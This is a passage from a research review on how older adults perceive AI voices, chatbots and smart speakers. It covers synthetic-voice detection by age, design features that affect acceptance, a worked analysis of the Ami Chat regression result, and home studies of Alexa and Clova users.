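Later experiments with better voices also found little effect of age. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used the commercial service ElevenLabs to copy the voices of 220 people. Their 300 listeners correctly identified 61% of the copies and 67% of the real voices. Listener age was unrelated to accuracy, with a coefficient of −0.004 per standard deviation of age (about 12 years). If the relationship is linear, the lower end of the margin of error implies that a 67-year-old would be right about 3 or 4 percentage points less often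 than a 35-year-old. However, the average listener was 35, so this estimate extrapolates from a sample with few older people.

The analysis also pooled accuracy for real and copied voices. If older listeners had been more inclined to call any voice real, their higher accuracy on real voices would have roughly offset their lower accuracy on copies, and the pooled figure would not have shown this tendency.

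In a larger study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) collected judgements from 1,768 players of an online game with voices from 138 synthesis systems. They found no meaningful trend with age, whereas older players had done worse in the 2021 version of the game, which used 13 older systems. But their comparison of age groups has a similar gap in coverage, since it includes only people aged 18 to 49 and not the ages at which Herrmann found a difference.

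Players of the game detected synthetic speech almost as often as in 2021 (71.2% of the time, compared with 72.9%), but correctly recognised real speech only 64.1% of the time, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that listeners have become more suspicious of all recorded speech. It is unknown whether people over 60 have become equally suspicious. If they haven't, they might now be better than younger people at recognising a real voice and worse at detecting a synthetic one.

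Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that cloned voices could sound as real as recordings of people. Their listeners were aged 18 to 65 and averaged about 36. Better synthesis has probably narrowed the age gap by making younger listeners worse at telling synthetic voices from human ones, but nobody has confirmed this by playing current voices to a large group of people in their seventies and eighties.

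Better voices don't necessarily change what people think of a device they know is a machine. Someone who cannot tell an assistant's voice from a recording of a person may still regard the assistant as a computer program because they bought it and set it up. Detection experiments withhold the knowledge that a voice is artificial, so their results are more relevant to an unexpected phone call than to a smart speaker the person owns.

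### Hearing, experience and a taste for the positive

Hearing loss does not seem to explain why older adults were worse at detecting synthetic speech. Age tends to reduce sensitivity to high-pitched sound first, and synthetic speech has less detail at high frequencies, so younger listeners might have been using cues that older listeners heard less well. But when Herrmann and Cui removed everything above about 4 kHz from some of the recordings, the age gap remained. In a later experiment, people who were worse at hearing spoken digits against background noise were slightly worse at detection, but the relationship disappeared when Herrmann and Cui analysed each age group separately. They had excluded people who wore hearing aids, so more severe hearing loss might still matter.

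They found better evidence for the role of prosody, the rhythm and melody of speech. Participants listened to an actor say neutral words in seven emotional tones, such as angry, sad or pleasantly surprised, and named the emotion. Older participants were worse at this, and in both age groups the people who did better were also better at detecting synthetic voices. Someone less sensitive to the melody of speech may not notice that a synthetic voice's melody is slightly flat. But this is a correlation, and general attentiveness could help with both tasks. Prosody also accounted for only part of the age gap. Rachman and Başkent (2025), in *Characterization of voice cue sensitivity and vocal emotion recognition*, note that it is unclear whether the decline in recognising vocal emotion comes from the senses or from changes in cognition.

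The Max Planck Society's *Human or machine?* (2026) describes a German experiment in which speakers of German, Spanish and Turkish rated human and synthetic voices speaking German. Listeners who did not know German rated the synthetic voices as more human-like than native speakers did, perhaps because they missed flaws in stress or phrasing that a German speaker would notice. The senior author, Pauline Larrouy-Maestri, says the group keeps finding that older adults also hear computer voices as more human, but does not yet know why.

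None of these explanations can fully account for the ratings of the simulated chatbot. Cohn and colleagues found no sign that the generational difference depended on whether people heard a voice, and hearing or prosody can hardly have influenced people who only read text. Gen Z's lower ratings probably had more to do with their expectations of the machine.

Experience with technology might shape those expectations. Cohn and colleagues suggest that people who have used AI systems more may be more alert to their mistakes and biases, but they did not measure participants' experience. If general familiarity with computers were the main influence, Millennials should have rated the system lower than Baby Boomers did, but their totals were almost identical. Experience with AI chatbots is a more plausible explanation, but it remains untested.

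The evidence on whether experience helps people detect synthetic voices is mixed. Herrmann and Cui's younger and older groups reported similar experience with assistants such as Alexa and Siri, and people with more experience were no better at the task. But using Alexa every day does not teach someone what an unexpected synthetic voice sounds like. Players in Müller and Choong's game, who learned the right answer after each recording, improved from 67% in their first five rounds to 71% after more than 15. Those who gave themselves the top rating for computer skills did about 4 percentage points better than the others. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that experience in information technology gave no advantage in the earlier version of the game.

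Another explanation comes from socioemotional selectivity theory, which proposes that as people age and expect to have less time left, they put more weight on emotionally meaningful goals and attend more to positive information. Older people might then notice an assistant's pleasant voice and overlook its awkward phrasing. Research on faces gives this some indirect support. Young adults like artificial faces more as they become more human-like, until the faces look almost real and become unsettling. Older adults have not shown this drop in liking, according to *Associative Memory and Trustworthiness of Artificial Faces in Young and Older Adults* (2025), which cites a 2020 study by Tu and colleagues.

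The chatbot ratings only partly fit a general preference for the positive. Among the items for which Cohn and colleagues reported a continuous trend, ratings of competence, a favourable quality, rose most steeply with age. However, Baby Boomers rated the system's answers as less accurate than average, which such a preference would not predict. Older people may also interpret the Godspeed items differently from younger people.

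### Ageing or generation

Even a reliable difference between age groups could arise either because people change as they grow older or because people born at different times differ throughout their lives, which is called a cohort effect. If Gen Z's low ratings are a cohort effect, today's 22-year-olds may still give low ratings at 70, whereas if the ratings reflect age, the same people should come to see machines as more human-like.

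Cohn and colleagues found that generation predicted the total score slightly better than a straight-line trend with age did, and they consider this consistent with generational differences. But they surveyed everyone at about the same time, so their generations are also age bands. The better fit shows only that ratings did not rise steadily with age. The same pattern would appear if ageing changed people's ratings only until about age 30.

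Researchers could follow the same people for years to see whether their ratings change with age. But machines and public attitudes would change too, and people might rate an assistant differently at 75 simply because assistants had improved. Replaying the original recordings would keep the machine constant, but voices that impressed people in 2023 may sound dated by 2033. Researchers could also survey a new group of 67-year-olds every few years. This would show whether successive groups differed, but not whether the difference came from their birth year or the year of the survey.

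Combining the two designs is better than using either alone, but it leaves a mathematical problem. Suppose that a person's rating depends on three straight-line trends:

rating = *a* × age + *p* × survey year + *c* × birth year

Age is the survey year minus the birth year. A researcher can therefore add any number to *a* and *c* and subtract it from *p* without changing any predicted rating. However much survey data they collect, researchers cannot tell which of these versions is right without a further assumption, such as that the survey year has no effect of its own. They can still use the combined design to detect departures from a straight line, such as a sudden drop between people born in 1996 and those born in 1997 that persists as both groups age.

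Measuring the suspected causes would help more. Every few years, researchers could test the same people's hearing, recognition of vocal emotion, knowledge of AI and ability to detect synthetic voices, and ask them to rate a known assistant. If a person's detection got worse as their recognition of emotion declined, a cohort effect could not explain the change, because their birth year is fixed.

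## Which features make an agent seem human-like, and whether older users want them

A designer can make an agent more like a person by changing how it talks, its personality, its body or what it reveals about itself. Some of these changes make older adults more willing to use the agent, and others make no detectable difference. It is harder to tell whether human-likeness itself appeals to them, because few researchers have measured how human-like each version seemed. Most have measured acceptance, usually by asking how strongly people intend to use a system.

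*Why should I use social chatbots?* applies the technology acceptance model to chatbots for social conversation. In this model, people's intention to use a system depends mainly on how useful and how easy to use they expect it to be. A social chatbot is useful if it is good at providing entertainment or social interaction. The model does not include human-likeness, so researchers who think it matters add it as a further predictor.

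### Formal and informal speech

*Like My Aunt Dorothy* (Chin, Desai and colleagues, 2023) tested conversational style in a "Wizard of Oz" experiment, in which participants believe they are talking to a machine but a hidden person operates it. Thirty-four people aged 50 to 64 and 24 aged 65 to 80 each spent about an hour alone in the study room of a simulated home. A smart speaker guided them through games on a tablet and asked them to reflect on each round, while a researcher in another room selected its lines from a script.

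Half of each age group heard a formal script and half an informal one, both in the same synthetic female voice. The formal script referred to the assistant in the third person ("RAVA will assist you throughout the study"). The informal script began with "Hey there" and included "I am excited to meet you". The scripts differed in several ways besides the word "I", and the pronoun alone made no detectable difference to the ratings Cohn and colleagues collected.

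Older adults who heard the informal script were much more willing to continue using the assistant than those who heard the formal one. The difference was largest among older people who scored low on agreeableness (how warm and cooperative a person is). Middle-aged participants were about equally willing either way. The style had no detectable effect on how likeable, intelligent or trustworthy the assistant seemed, so it is unclear why older adults preferred the informal one. Only about 12 older people heard each script, so the result needs repeating.

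The informal script was also not very informal. When 145 people rated recordings online from 1 (informal) to 7 (formal), it averaged 3.99 and the formal script averaged 5.27. The experiment therefore didn't test a much chattier assistant, which older adults might not like.

Chin and colleagues also asked participants to complete the phrase "RAVA is like a ...". Both age groups most often compared it to a person, ahead of smart technology such as Siri and objects such as an alarm clock. Older adults tended to compare the formal assistant to a professional, such as a librarian or teacher, and the informal one to a friend or relative. Formality thus seems to have changed what kind of person the assistant resembled more than whether it resembled a person. Because the question asked for a comparison, the answers are weak evidence about whether anyone thought the assistant was aware.

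### A warm or a blunt assistant

In *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026) varied an assistant's personality while keeping its voice the same. They recruited 140 older adults in the United States (average age 66) to view illustrated stories online. In each story, an assistant called Robin gave a reminder or an emergency alert to Arthur, an older adult living alone, and then explained why.

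GPT-5 wrote four versions of each explanation, showing high agreeableness, low agreeableness, high extraversion or low extraversion. All four cited the same facts, and 35 participants heard each version. On rubbish day, the agreeable version of Robin added "I thought a reminder now might be helpful", while the disagreeable version told Arthur to "take it out now".

Participants rated the agreeable Robin higher for empathy, likeability, trust, reliance and the quality of its explanations, and they were more willing to adopt it. The effect size for willingness to adopt was 0.32, which means that a randomly chosen participant who heard the agreeable version would be more willing than one who heard the other version about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. High and low extraversion produced no detectable difference on any measure.

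The agreeable Robin did not seem more intelligent than the disagreeable one. But more than half of all answers to the intelligence items were at the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference to appear.

These results do not show that older adults want an assistant to seem human. Mathur and colleagues did not measure human-likeness, and people can be rude as well as polite. The study also had no neutral version, so participants may have disliked the orders rather than liked the warmth. They were judging how Robin treated Arthur, and might respond differently to an assistant in their own home.

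Another part of the experiment suggests that an assistant can appeal to older adults while sounding mechanical. Some of Robin's explanations recalled what Arthur had told it, as a friend might, and others cited readings from sensors in the home. Participants were slightly more willing to adopt Robin when it cited sensors, by an average of 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. For the low-extraversion Robin, which spoke in short factual sentences, the difference was 0.63 points. Older adults may simply find a sensor reading a better reason for an alert than a remembered conversation.

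### A body

A robot's body gives people more human-like cues than a smart speaker does, but it doesn't always improve their experience. Japanese researchers gave a small humanoid robot and a smart speaker the same software and synthetic voice, and had each lead group conversations among older adults. Both encouraged quiet people to speak and stopped others from talking for too long. The main experiment had 36 participants and compared the two devices over four sessions.

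Talkative participants had a worse experience with the robot than with the speaker, although the researchers had expected the robot to be better. The researchers concluded that being artificial helped the agent in both forms, because managing who speaks is socially uncomfortable. People may take less offence when a machine cuts them off than when a person does. A more human-like agent could therefore be less welcome for this task, though the result may not apply to an agent that keeps one person company.

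### Scripted and generated conversation

People might accept a robot more readily if its replies come from a large language model rather than a script. In *Personalization and Generative Dialogue in Social Robotics for Eldercare*, Pozzi, Nasato and colleagues (2026) tested this with TIAGo, the robot that Tobis and colleagues also studied. Eighteen adults with an average age of 22 and 18 with an average age of 76 each had three five-minute conversations with it in Italian.

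In one conversation, the robot ignored the content of what people said and worked through a fixed list of lines, each opening with a phrase such as "I see" and ending with a question. In another, GPT-3.5 generated the replies. In the third, GPT-3.5 also had a profile of the person, including their education, work, interests and personality. The order of the conversations was random.

After each conversation, participants completed a 25-item questionnaire on their acceptance of the robot, including trust, enjoyment, usefulness and intention to use it. Neither conversation type nor age group made a significant difference overall. The older group's median for intention to use the robot was 3 out of 5 after each of the three conversations.

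However, age and type of conversation interacted significantly (*p* = 0.005). On average, the younger adults found the scripted robot less sociable, adaptable and useful than the other two versions, but the older adults did not. None of the differences between individual pairs of conversations remained significant after Pozzi and colleagues corrected for the large number of comparisons, so it is uncertain where the age groups differed.

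One possible explanation is that younger people were better at noticing that the scripted robot did not understand them. But some older participants said in interviews that they had noticed a difference, even though their questionnaire answers were much the same for all the conversations. People can notice that a conversation is more natural without wanting to use the robot more.

Technical problems probably also obscured the benefits of the generated replies. The robot took about 13 seconds to respond when it used GPT-3.5, compared with about 10 seconds when it used the script. Eight of the 18 older participants said its speech was sometimes hard to understand. Ratings of social presence were low in every condition, which Pozzi and colleagues take to mean that the robot did not seem very human-like. They ran the experiment in May 2024, and newer models with faster and more natural speech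 might produce a larger difference.

### An agent that talks about its feelings

A chatbot can also seem more human-like by describing its own feelings and experiences. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* (Jang, Lee and Song, 2026) studied this with 193 Korean university students (average age 23). The students chatted briefly by text with an AI counsellor called Cure about academic stress, relationships and time management. Cure's messages were scripted, and the students chose their replies from prepared answers.

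The script had three versions. The first gave information as plain fact, the second presented a painful experience as something a person had told Cure during its work, and the third presented the experience as Cure's own and described how bad it had felt. About half of the students saw a photograph of a woman beside Cure's messages, and the rest saw a faceless robotic device.

When Cure looked like a machine, the students felt closest to it after it retold somebody else's experience. They rated intimacy at 4.21 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.25 when Cure gave only facts, and the rating was lower again when Cure claimed the painful experience as its own. When Cure had a human face, intimacy generally rose as Cure revealed more. Trust ratings followed a similar pattern.

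Jang and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the drop in liking for robots and faces that look almost human. Here, Cure's mechanical appearance did not match its claim to deep feeling. The students did not find that claim significantly more inappropriate than the other versions, so inappropriateness is unlikely to explain the result.

A separate group of 41 adults aged 25 to 58 read all three versions and rated Cure's capacity for experience. The average rating rose from 3.24 for plain facts to 3.78 for the retold story and 4.34 for the personal one. An agent can therefore lead people to attribute more feeling to it just by claiming to have feelings, even when the claim is scripted.

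The main experiment has a weakness in its most important group, in which a machine-like Cure retold somebody else's experience. Jang and colleagues excluded 21 people from this group because an unusual number of responses had arrived within a short time and differed from the rest. The remaining 31 people gave the highest ratings for a machine-like counsellor. The results may also not apply to older adults, who have not shown the drop in liking for almost-human faces that young adults have.

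### Seeming genuine without seeming human

*Perceived authenticity* is how genuine and responsive an agent's replies seem. It differs from how human the agent seems, since a chatbot might give attentive replies that are obviously a machine's.

Jang and colleagues asked students how authentic, sincere and genuine the chatbot Cure felt. Its authenticity score was lower with a photograph of a woman (3.40 out of 7) than with a robotic picture (3.86). It also scored lower on the Godspeed anthropomorphism scale with the photograph, so adding a human-like cue can make an agent seem less human-like. Perhaps some students found a human face on a chatbot fake, which would lower both ratings because one of the Godspeed items runs from fake to natural.

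### The Ami Chat study

A study in Singapore measured the authenticity, human-likeness and acceptance of chatbots among older adults. Psychologist Yow Wei Quin and her team at the Singapore University of Technology and Design published it in *Innovation in Aging*, and Asia Research News summarises the results in *Chatbot companions win over older adults by being genuine rather than ‘human’*.

The team invited 140 people aged 60 to 89 to talk to Ami Chat, a chatbot they built with a large language model. Users speak to it rather than type, and it has large buttons and a cartoon avatar of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman who answers in short, colloquial phrases. After one session, participants answered questions about their attitudes and whether they intended to use a social chatbot in daily life.

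Some of the questions came from the Senior Technology Acceptance Model, a model for older people that includes factors such as ease of use and health. These factors explained 26% of the variation in participants' intentions. The team then added three measures: how human-like the chatbot seemed, how authentic it seemed, and how closely the exchange resembled a conversation with a friend. Together, these explained a further 27%, but that figure does not show how much human-likeness contributed on its own.

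Participants were keener to use Ami Chat if they felt confident and supported in using it, found it authentic and felt close to it during the conversation. People who rated their health less positively were also keener, mainly those who had trouble concentrating or were less satisfied with life. But once the team had accounted for closeness, people who found the chatbot more human-like were less keen to use it.

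Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports that participants who found Ami Chat more human-like had a lower intention to use it, but leaves out the condition about closeness. Without that condition, the claim could be false even if the original result is correct.

### How a positive correlation becomes a negative coefficient

A correlation measures whether two ratings rise and fall together across everyone in a study. A regression coefficient measures how one rating changes with another when the other predictors stay the same. With standardised ratings and two predictors, the coefficient for human-likeness is

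beta = (*a* − *b* × *c*) / (1 − *c*²)

where *a* is the correlation between intention and human-likeness, *b* is the correlation between intention and closeness, and *c* is the correlation between human-likeness and closeness.

Suppose that *a* is 0.30, *b* is 0.60 and *c* is 0.70 (these numbers are invented). People who find the chatbot more human-like then tend to be more willing to use it, but the coefficient for human-likeness is (0.30 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.49), or about −0.24. Swapping *a* and *b* gives a coefficient of 0.76 for closeness.

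The table applies these coefficients to three imaginary users. Each number is the distance from the average rating, in standard deviations.

| User | Human-likeness | Closeness | Predicted intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | +1 | 0 | −0.24 |
| C | +1 | +0.7 | +0.30 |

User B finds the chatbot more human-like than User A does but feels no closer to it, so the model predicts a lower intention for B. User C finds it as human-like as B does and also feels closer to it. C is more typical than B, because a correlation of 0.70 means that people one standard deviation above average on human-likeness are, on average, 0.7 standard deviations above average on closeness. The negative coefficient describes the difference between A and B, while the positive correlation reflects the more common difference between A and C.

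The coefficient is negative whenever *a* is smaller than *b* × *c*. This can happen when human-likeness and closeness are strongly correlated and closeness is the better predictor of intention.

### Whether the headline is right

The summary of the 140-person study gives neither the coefficient for human-likeness nor its simple correlation with intention. An earlier study by the same laboratory, *Older Adults’ Attitude Towards and Intent to Use of AI-Powered Conversational Agents* (Sou, Lau and colleagues, 2025), gives some indication of what the correlation might be. In that study, 32 people aged 66 to 85 talked to Ami Chat for about 20 minutes. The coefficients were 1.30 for closeness and −0.65 for human-likeness.

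A standardised coefficient above 1 is unusual and suggests that the predictors overlap heavily. If closeness and human-likeness were the only two predictors of intention, the coefficients imply that

*a* = −0.65 + 1.30 × *c*

and that the share of variation explained is

0.65² + 1.30² − 2 × 0.65 × 1.30 × *c* = 2.11 − 1.69 × *c*

This share cannot be more than 1, so *c* must be at least 0.66, which means *a*, the simple correlation between human-likeness and intention, must be at least 0.21. On these assumptions, the older people who found Ami Chat more human-like were more willing to use it, which is the opposite of the headline.

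The calculation holds only if the model had no other predictors and the coefficients were standardised, neither of which is clear from the abstract. The sample was also very small, and the correlation in the larger study could be different. Even so, the negative coefficients are not enough to establish that older adults prefer less human-like chatbots.

The results also don't show what would happen if a designer made Ami Chat less human-like. Everyone used the same version, so the researchers could only compare people who perceived it differently. If human-likeness helps users feel close to a chatbot, making it less human-like could reduce that closeness and make them less willing to use it. A regression that holds closeness constant leaves out that effect.

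The closeness measure makes the coefficient even harder to interpret. Participants rated how much the exchange was like talking to a friend, and friends are usually human, so this rating may already have captured some of what people liked about Ami Chat's human-likeness. The coefficient might then reflect a reaction to something else, such as the avatar or the voice.

Asia Research News reports Yow's interpretation that users may value good conversation from a chatbot without wanting it to pretend to be a person. This is plausible and fits the negative coefficient. A direct test would randomly assign older adults to equally responsive versions of Ami Chat, some clearly presented as machines and others designed to imitate a person. The researchers could then compare how willing each group was to use the chatbot and check whether closeness explained any difference.

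### Where human-likeness goes with acceptance

Other studies have found that people are more willing to use agents that seem more human-like. In the smart speaker experiment by Chin and colleagues, social presence, or how easily people could imagine the assistant as a real person, correlated at 0.46 with their intention to continue using it. Participants' ratings of how sociable the assistant was correlated at 0.36 with intention and 0.45 with social presence. Using the formula above, social presence still has a positive coefficient of 0.37 after accounting for sociability.

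This is compatible with the result for Ami Chat, because finding an assistant sociable differs from feeling close to it. The correlations also combine the 24 older participants with the 34 middle-aged ones. Still, the calculation shows that accounting for a social quality of the agent does not always make the association with human-likeness negative.

*Integrating artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare* reports a survey of 158 people aged 60 and over in Saudi Arabia about health chatbots. It defines perceived humanness as the extent to which people regard something as human. More satisfied users saw the chatbots as more human, and this partly accounted for their stronger intention to keep using them. The survey collected everything at one time, so it cannot show whether being satisfied with a chatbot makes people see it as more human or whether seeing it as human makes them more satisfied.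 Some of the earlier research that the article cites suggests the second explanation.

*Exploring the psychological factors influencing intention to use AI virtual companions*, a survey about companion products, also found a positive association between perceived human-likeness and intention to use them. The model included usefulness, enjoyment and trust, so the association was not simply due to people who saw the companions as human-like also enjoying or trusting them more. It did not include closeness, the factor that mattered in the Ami Chat analysis. Age changed the strength of some relationships in the model, so the overall result may not apply to older adults.

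Human-like descriptions can affect people's attitudes to AI before they use it. In an experiment on news content, researchers found that describing AI in human terms gave older adults a more favourable attitude towards it. They attributed this partly to how psychologically distant AI felt to participants. The experiment examined attitudes to AI in general after reading about it, whereas the Singapore study examined reactions to a particular chatbot after talking to it. A human-like description might attract someone to a chatbot that they then find too human-like in conversation.

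The studies also cover different kinds of use. The Saudi survey measured whether people intended to continue using health chatbots, and Yow's team asked whether people would adopt a social chatbot after trying it once. Someone might appreciate a human-like manner in a chatbot that explains their medication but find it off-putting in one that offers friendship, or the reverse.

Nearly all of this evidence is about stated intentions, and people who say they would use an agent may not use it. Yow's team acknowledges this limitation and plans to follow older adults as they use the chatbot, now called Ami-Go, in everyday life over longer periods.

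## How older users classify an assistant they live with

People who live with an assistant for weeks have time to decide what sort of thing it is, and to change their minds. The study by Pradhan and colleagues is still the most detailed account of how older adults do this. The participants were six women and one man. Five lived in senior housing, three of them in low-income units, and two lived in their own homes. The researchers set up an Echo Dot for each person, taught them to use it and interviewed them four times over three weeks. They also collected the device's command log and used automated daily phone calls to ask how each person had used it. They acknowledge that the calls may have prompted people to use it more.

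### Person and object

All seven participants called Alexa "she" or "her", and three called it a friend. Several of the same people also described it as an object, a machine or a programmed voice. Pradhan and colleagues concluded that people moved fluidly between classifying it as human-like and as an object.

A user's classification of the device could change in a moment. A 71-year-old woman said she could think of Alexa as a person while it was answering her, but when it sat there doing nothing, "It's just an object". The classification could also depend on where the device was. The oldest participant, aged 83, said that talking to Alexa was like having someone in the room, but she didn't use it from the kitchen next door while cooking because she was used to drying her hands before picking up a phone. Alexa works by voice, so she seems to have thought of it at those times as another appliance.

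The interviews point to several conditions that went with each view.

| Condition | More like a person | More like an object |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | It returned a greeting or made small talk | It asked questions but ignored the answers |
| Personal attention | It used the person's name | It seemed to give everybody the same lines |
| What the user wanted | Company at home | Help with a task (the researchers' suggestion) |
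| Place | In the same room, or audible as the user walked about | In another room and apparently out of reach |
| Moment | During a conversation | While it sat silent |

The 75-year-old who called Alexa a phantom friend cared a great deal about being addressed by name. "Don't just talk to me, acknowledge me," she said.

Over the three weeks, some people came to see Alexa as more of an object and others as more of a friend.

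These conditions are hypotheses more than findings, because nobody varied them one at a time. The analysis also assumes that the words people use for a thing reveal how they classify it.

### Later home studies

*Differences in Interactions with a Conversational Agent* (Oh, Chung and Ju, 2020) compared 12 older and seven younger users of Clova, a Korean smart speaker, over 14 days in 13 homes. "Older" meant 50 or over, so the group probably included people too young for most research on ageing. In interviews, about half of the older group described Clova as a conversational partner. Only one of the seven younger participants saw it as a companion, and the rest treated it as a tool.

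In the logs, casual conversation made up a larger share of the younger group's commands than of the older group's, though the difference was not significant and two talkative people may explain it. The younger participants chatted to Clova about as much as the older ones but rarely described it as company.

The difference in the interviews may not be due to age. All the younger participants had full-time jobs and spent less time at home, whereas seven of the older ones were retired. Most of the younger group had also owned or tried a smart speaker or seen one advertised, and several said Clova fell short of their expectations.

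Tang, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *I Want to Continue the Conversation, But She's Gone*, studied people more like those in the 2019 study. They gave Echo Dots for eight weeks to 13 people who lived alone and had never used a voice assistant. Their average age was 76. All 13 described the device mainly as a helpful tool, and one called it a "gadget". But 12 also appreciated its quiet presence, and one of those 12 heard "signs of life" in its greetings.

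Participants also answered three questions about loneliness before and after. On a scale from 3 to 9, where a higher score means less loneliness, the average rose from 6.6 to 7.9. But 12 of the 13 reported no change in their sense of social connection. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers' two visits and weekly check-ins may have provided company. Tang and colleagues do not claim to have shown a change in loneliness.

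A smaller study reached a more positive conclusion. *Like another human being in the room* describes five of the "oldest old" (usually people in their eighties and above) who had smart speakers for eight weeks. One man said, "I have company in my flat now". Both studies lasted eight weeks, so the length of use cannot explain why one group spoke of company and the other of a tool. The difference might come from the participants' ages and circumstances, or from the questions they were asked. Asking whether a device relieves loneliness encourages people to compare it with a friend, and a smart speaker does badly in that comparison.

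Longer use does not seem to settle how older users classify an assistant either. O'Connell, Quinn and colleagues (2021), in *Accommodating Communication with Conversational Agents*, gave a Google Home Mini to 15 people aged 65 and over for ten weeks. In their preliminary analysis, some attitudes became firmer and others changed.

Two interview studies cover longer periods. *Investigating the Integration and the Long-Term Use of Smart Speakers* (Chang, Sheng and Gu, 2024) covers 20 older adults who had used a smart speaker for more than six months. *Studying Exploration & Long-Term Use of Voice Assistants by Older Adults* covers ten residents of a care community who had used Alexa for at least a year. They used it for routine tasks, to lift their mood and to help them socialise with other people. Both studies recruited people who had kept using the device, so they leave out anyone who decided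 it was a useless object and stopped using it.

Nearly all of these devices gave scripted replies. *Exploring Older Adults Perceptions of Personalities of LLM-Powered Conversational Companions* (Shahid, 2025), a University of Virginia thesis, instead tested a smart speaker that used a large language model and was given different personalities. Older adults tried it in a laboratory and then at home. They could tell the personalities apart and preferred different ones. Readers can also tell the characters in a novel apart, so this does not show that the participants believed the speaker was conscious.

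There is little evidence from older adults who have lived with a language-model companion for months. *Dialogue Agents that Share Family Information to Strengthen Grandparent-Grandchild Relationships* (2026) notes that few studies have looked at older adults using chatbots in natural settings. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes one such trial, still in its early stages, in which older people living independently in an assisted living community talk to a language model through Echo Dots in their apartments.

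### When the conversation breaks down

Smart speakers make errors often enough to influence how people see them. In *Situated Understanding of Errors in Older Adults' Interactions with Voice Assistants*, Mahmood, Wang and Huang (2024) put Echo Dots in 15 homes for four weeks. The 19 residents were aged 66 to 94. An attached recorder captured each exchange and the ten seconds after it, so the researchers could hear how people reacted.

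About a quarter of the 2,552 exchanges (632) went wrong. The weekly rate stayed between 20% and 30%, so practice did not help much. In the most common problem (204 cases), Alexa recognized the words correctly but misinterpreted the request.

Mahmood and colleagues did not ask whether these failures made Alexa seem less like a person, but interviews from other homes suggest that some kinds do. One of Tang and colleagues' participants wanted the device to keep track of what they had just said, and complained after a friendly greeting, "I want to continue the conversation but she's gone". Another found "the routineness of her responses" demotivating. In the 2019 study, the 83-year-old objected that Alexa probably said the same thing to everybody, when "a conversation is supposed to be personal".

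These complaints are about forgetting and repetition, which may do more than mishearing to make a device seem like an object. When Alexa spelled "parade" for a woman who had asked for "puree", it made a mistake that a person could have made, but a person would be much less likely to forget the previous sentence every time. No study appears to have compared these effects directly.

Frequent errors do not by themselves make people regard an assistant as a machine. Clova failed somewhat more often for the older group than for the younger one, although the difference was not significant, and the older group was still more inclined to call it a companion. One older participant found its replies comforting "whether it provided right or wrong answer". People may forgive wrong answers when they mainly want a response.

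Mahmood and colleagues also recorded some forgiving reactions. People responded aloud to 87 of the errors. They said "no" 27 times and interrupted Alexa 21 times, but laughed 14 times and thanked it six times.

The effect of delays is less clear. A younger Clova user complained that "her reaction is too slow" when he wanted to change the volume, but he did not say that the delay made it seem less human. A pause could seem like thinking or like a fault, depending on its length and what the user had asked.

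Language models should reduce forgetting and repetition. In the last two weeks of their study, Mahmood and colleagues let participants talk to ChatGPT through Alexa. About 31% of these exchanges failed, compared with 43% of ordinary questions to Alexa. But people in only four of the homes tried it, too few to show whether better conversation changed what they thought the device was. A 75-year-old man refused on principle, saying of artificial conversation, "It's just repugnant to me." A more fluent machine might only make someone like him distinguish more sharply between machines and people.

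### What pronouns, names and thanks show

The home studies give further reasons not to infer people's beliefs about an assistant from how they talk to it or about it. The man in the 2019 study said "she worked fine" about an Echo Dot that had stopped responding the day before, but people also call cars and boats "she". The woman with the phantom friend called Alexa "it" even while describing how it made her laugh. The participant who complained that "she's gone" belonged to a group in which everybody called the device a tool.

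Pronouns in the Korean study are even weaker evidence. Korean speakers often leave pronouns out, so translators may have added some of the uses of "she" and "her" in the published quotations.

Pradhan and colleagues point out that Purington's study, mentioned earlier, counted saying "Alexa" as a sign of personification, but users have to say the name to wake the device. Mahmood and colleagues' participants called it "Alexis" 49 times and got no answer, which suggests that some of them treated the name as a command they had trouble remembering. Although people also nickname their cars, a nickname that a user invented would be better evidence of affection.

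Older users sometimes thank Alexa to make a reminder stop. Among 251 exchanges about reminders, 88 failed, and 69 of those failures occurred when someone was trying to stop a ringing reminder. They often said "Thank you" or "I got it", but the reminder kept ringing because Alexa required a word such as "stop". These users evidently expected Alexa to understand the hint as a person would, but that doesn't imply they thought it would enjoy being thanked.

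Confiding in a device seems more revealing. One older Clova user told it "I am lonely" and asked it how to express love to someone. This shows some trust or need, but people also confide in diaries. What people say when the subject of feelings comes up is better evidence. Another older participant, who lived alone, said it would be great "if she really had feelings", which implies that she did not think Clova had any. (The pronoun and the belief point in opposite directions, at least in translation.)

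### Tool, pet, carer and warden

Researchers can ask what role an assistant plays instead of whether it seems human. *The Tool, the Pet, the Carer & the Warden* (Pemberton, Mehandjiev and Carter, 2026) presents a framework of four roles, developed from interviews with 13 people aged 60 to 70 in Manchester. Each participant spent a single session, averaging 76 minutes, in a panoramic simulation of a living room. They each tried two of four agents with the same capabilities: a voice with no visible device (called House), an Alexa speaker, a robotic cat called Kitty and a humanoid robot called Ziggy.

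The framework has two dimensions. *Relationship tolerance* is how willing the person is to have a social or emotional relationship with the agent. The article defines *autonomy* in two ways, first as how independently the device acts and later as how far it preserves the user's independence. Only the later definition fits the framework, since an assistant classified as a warden may act very independently but leaves the user little freedom.

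| | User keeps less independence | User keeps more independence |
|---|---|---|
| **Welcomes a relationship** | Carer (Kitty, Ziggy) | Pet (Kitty, Alexa) |
| **Does not want a relationship** | Warden (Ziggy, House) | Tool (Alexa, House) |

Older users described each agent in contrasting ways. A 70-year-old woman compared Ziggy to "a remote carer" with her best interests at heart, but also wanted it to be less "in your face". One man called Alexa "just a piece of software", while others found some companionship in it.

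The tasks may have encouraged participants to see the agent as a warden. In one, it interrupted them in the bathroom over suspected dehydration, and in another it brought up their frequent visits to the toilet. Fewer participants might have seen it that way if the session had consisted of music and weather reports. Pemberton and colleagues also warn that a short simulation cannot show how trust or resistance would develop in a person's own home.

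Still, the framework shows a weakness in any single scale from machine to human. Carer and warden are both human roles, so an agent could seem equally human-like in either, but people welcome a carer and resent a warden. A pet has no obvious place on the scale because it is neither a person nor a machine.

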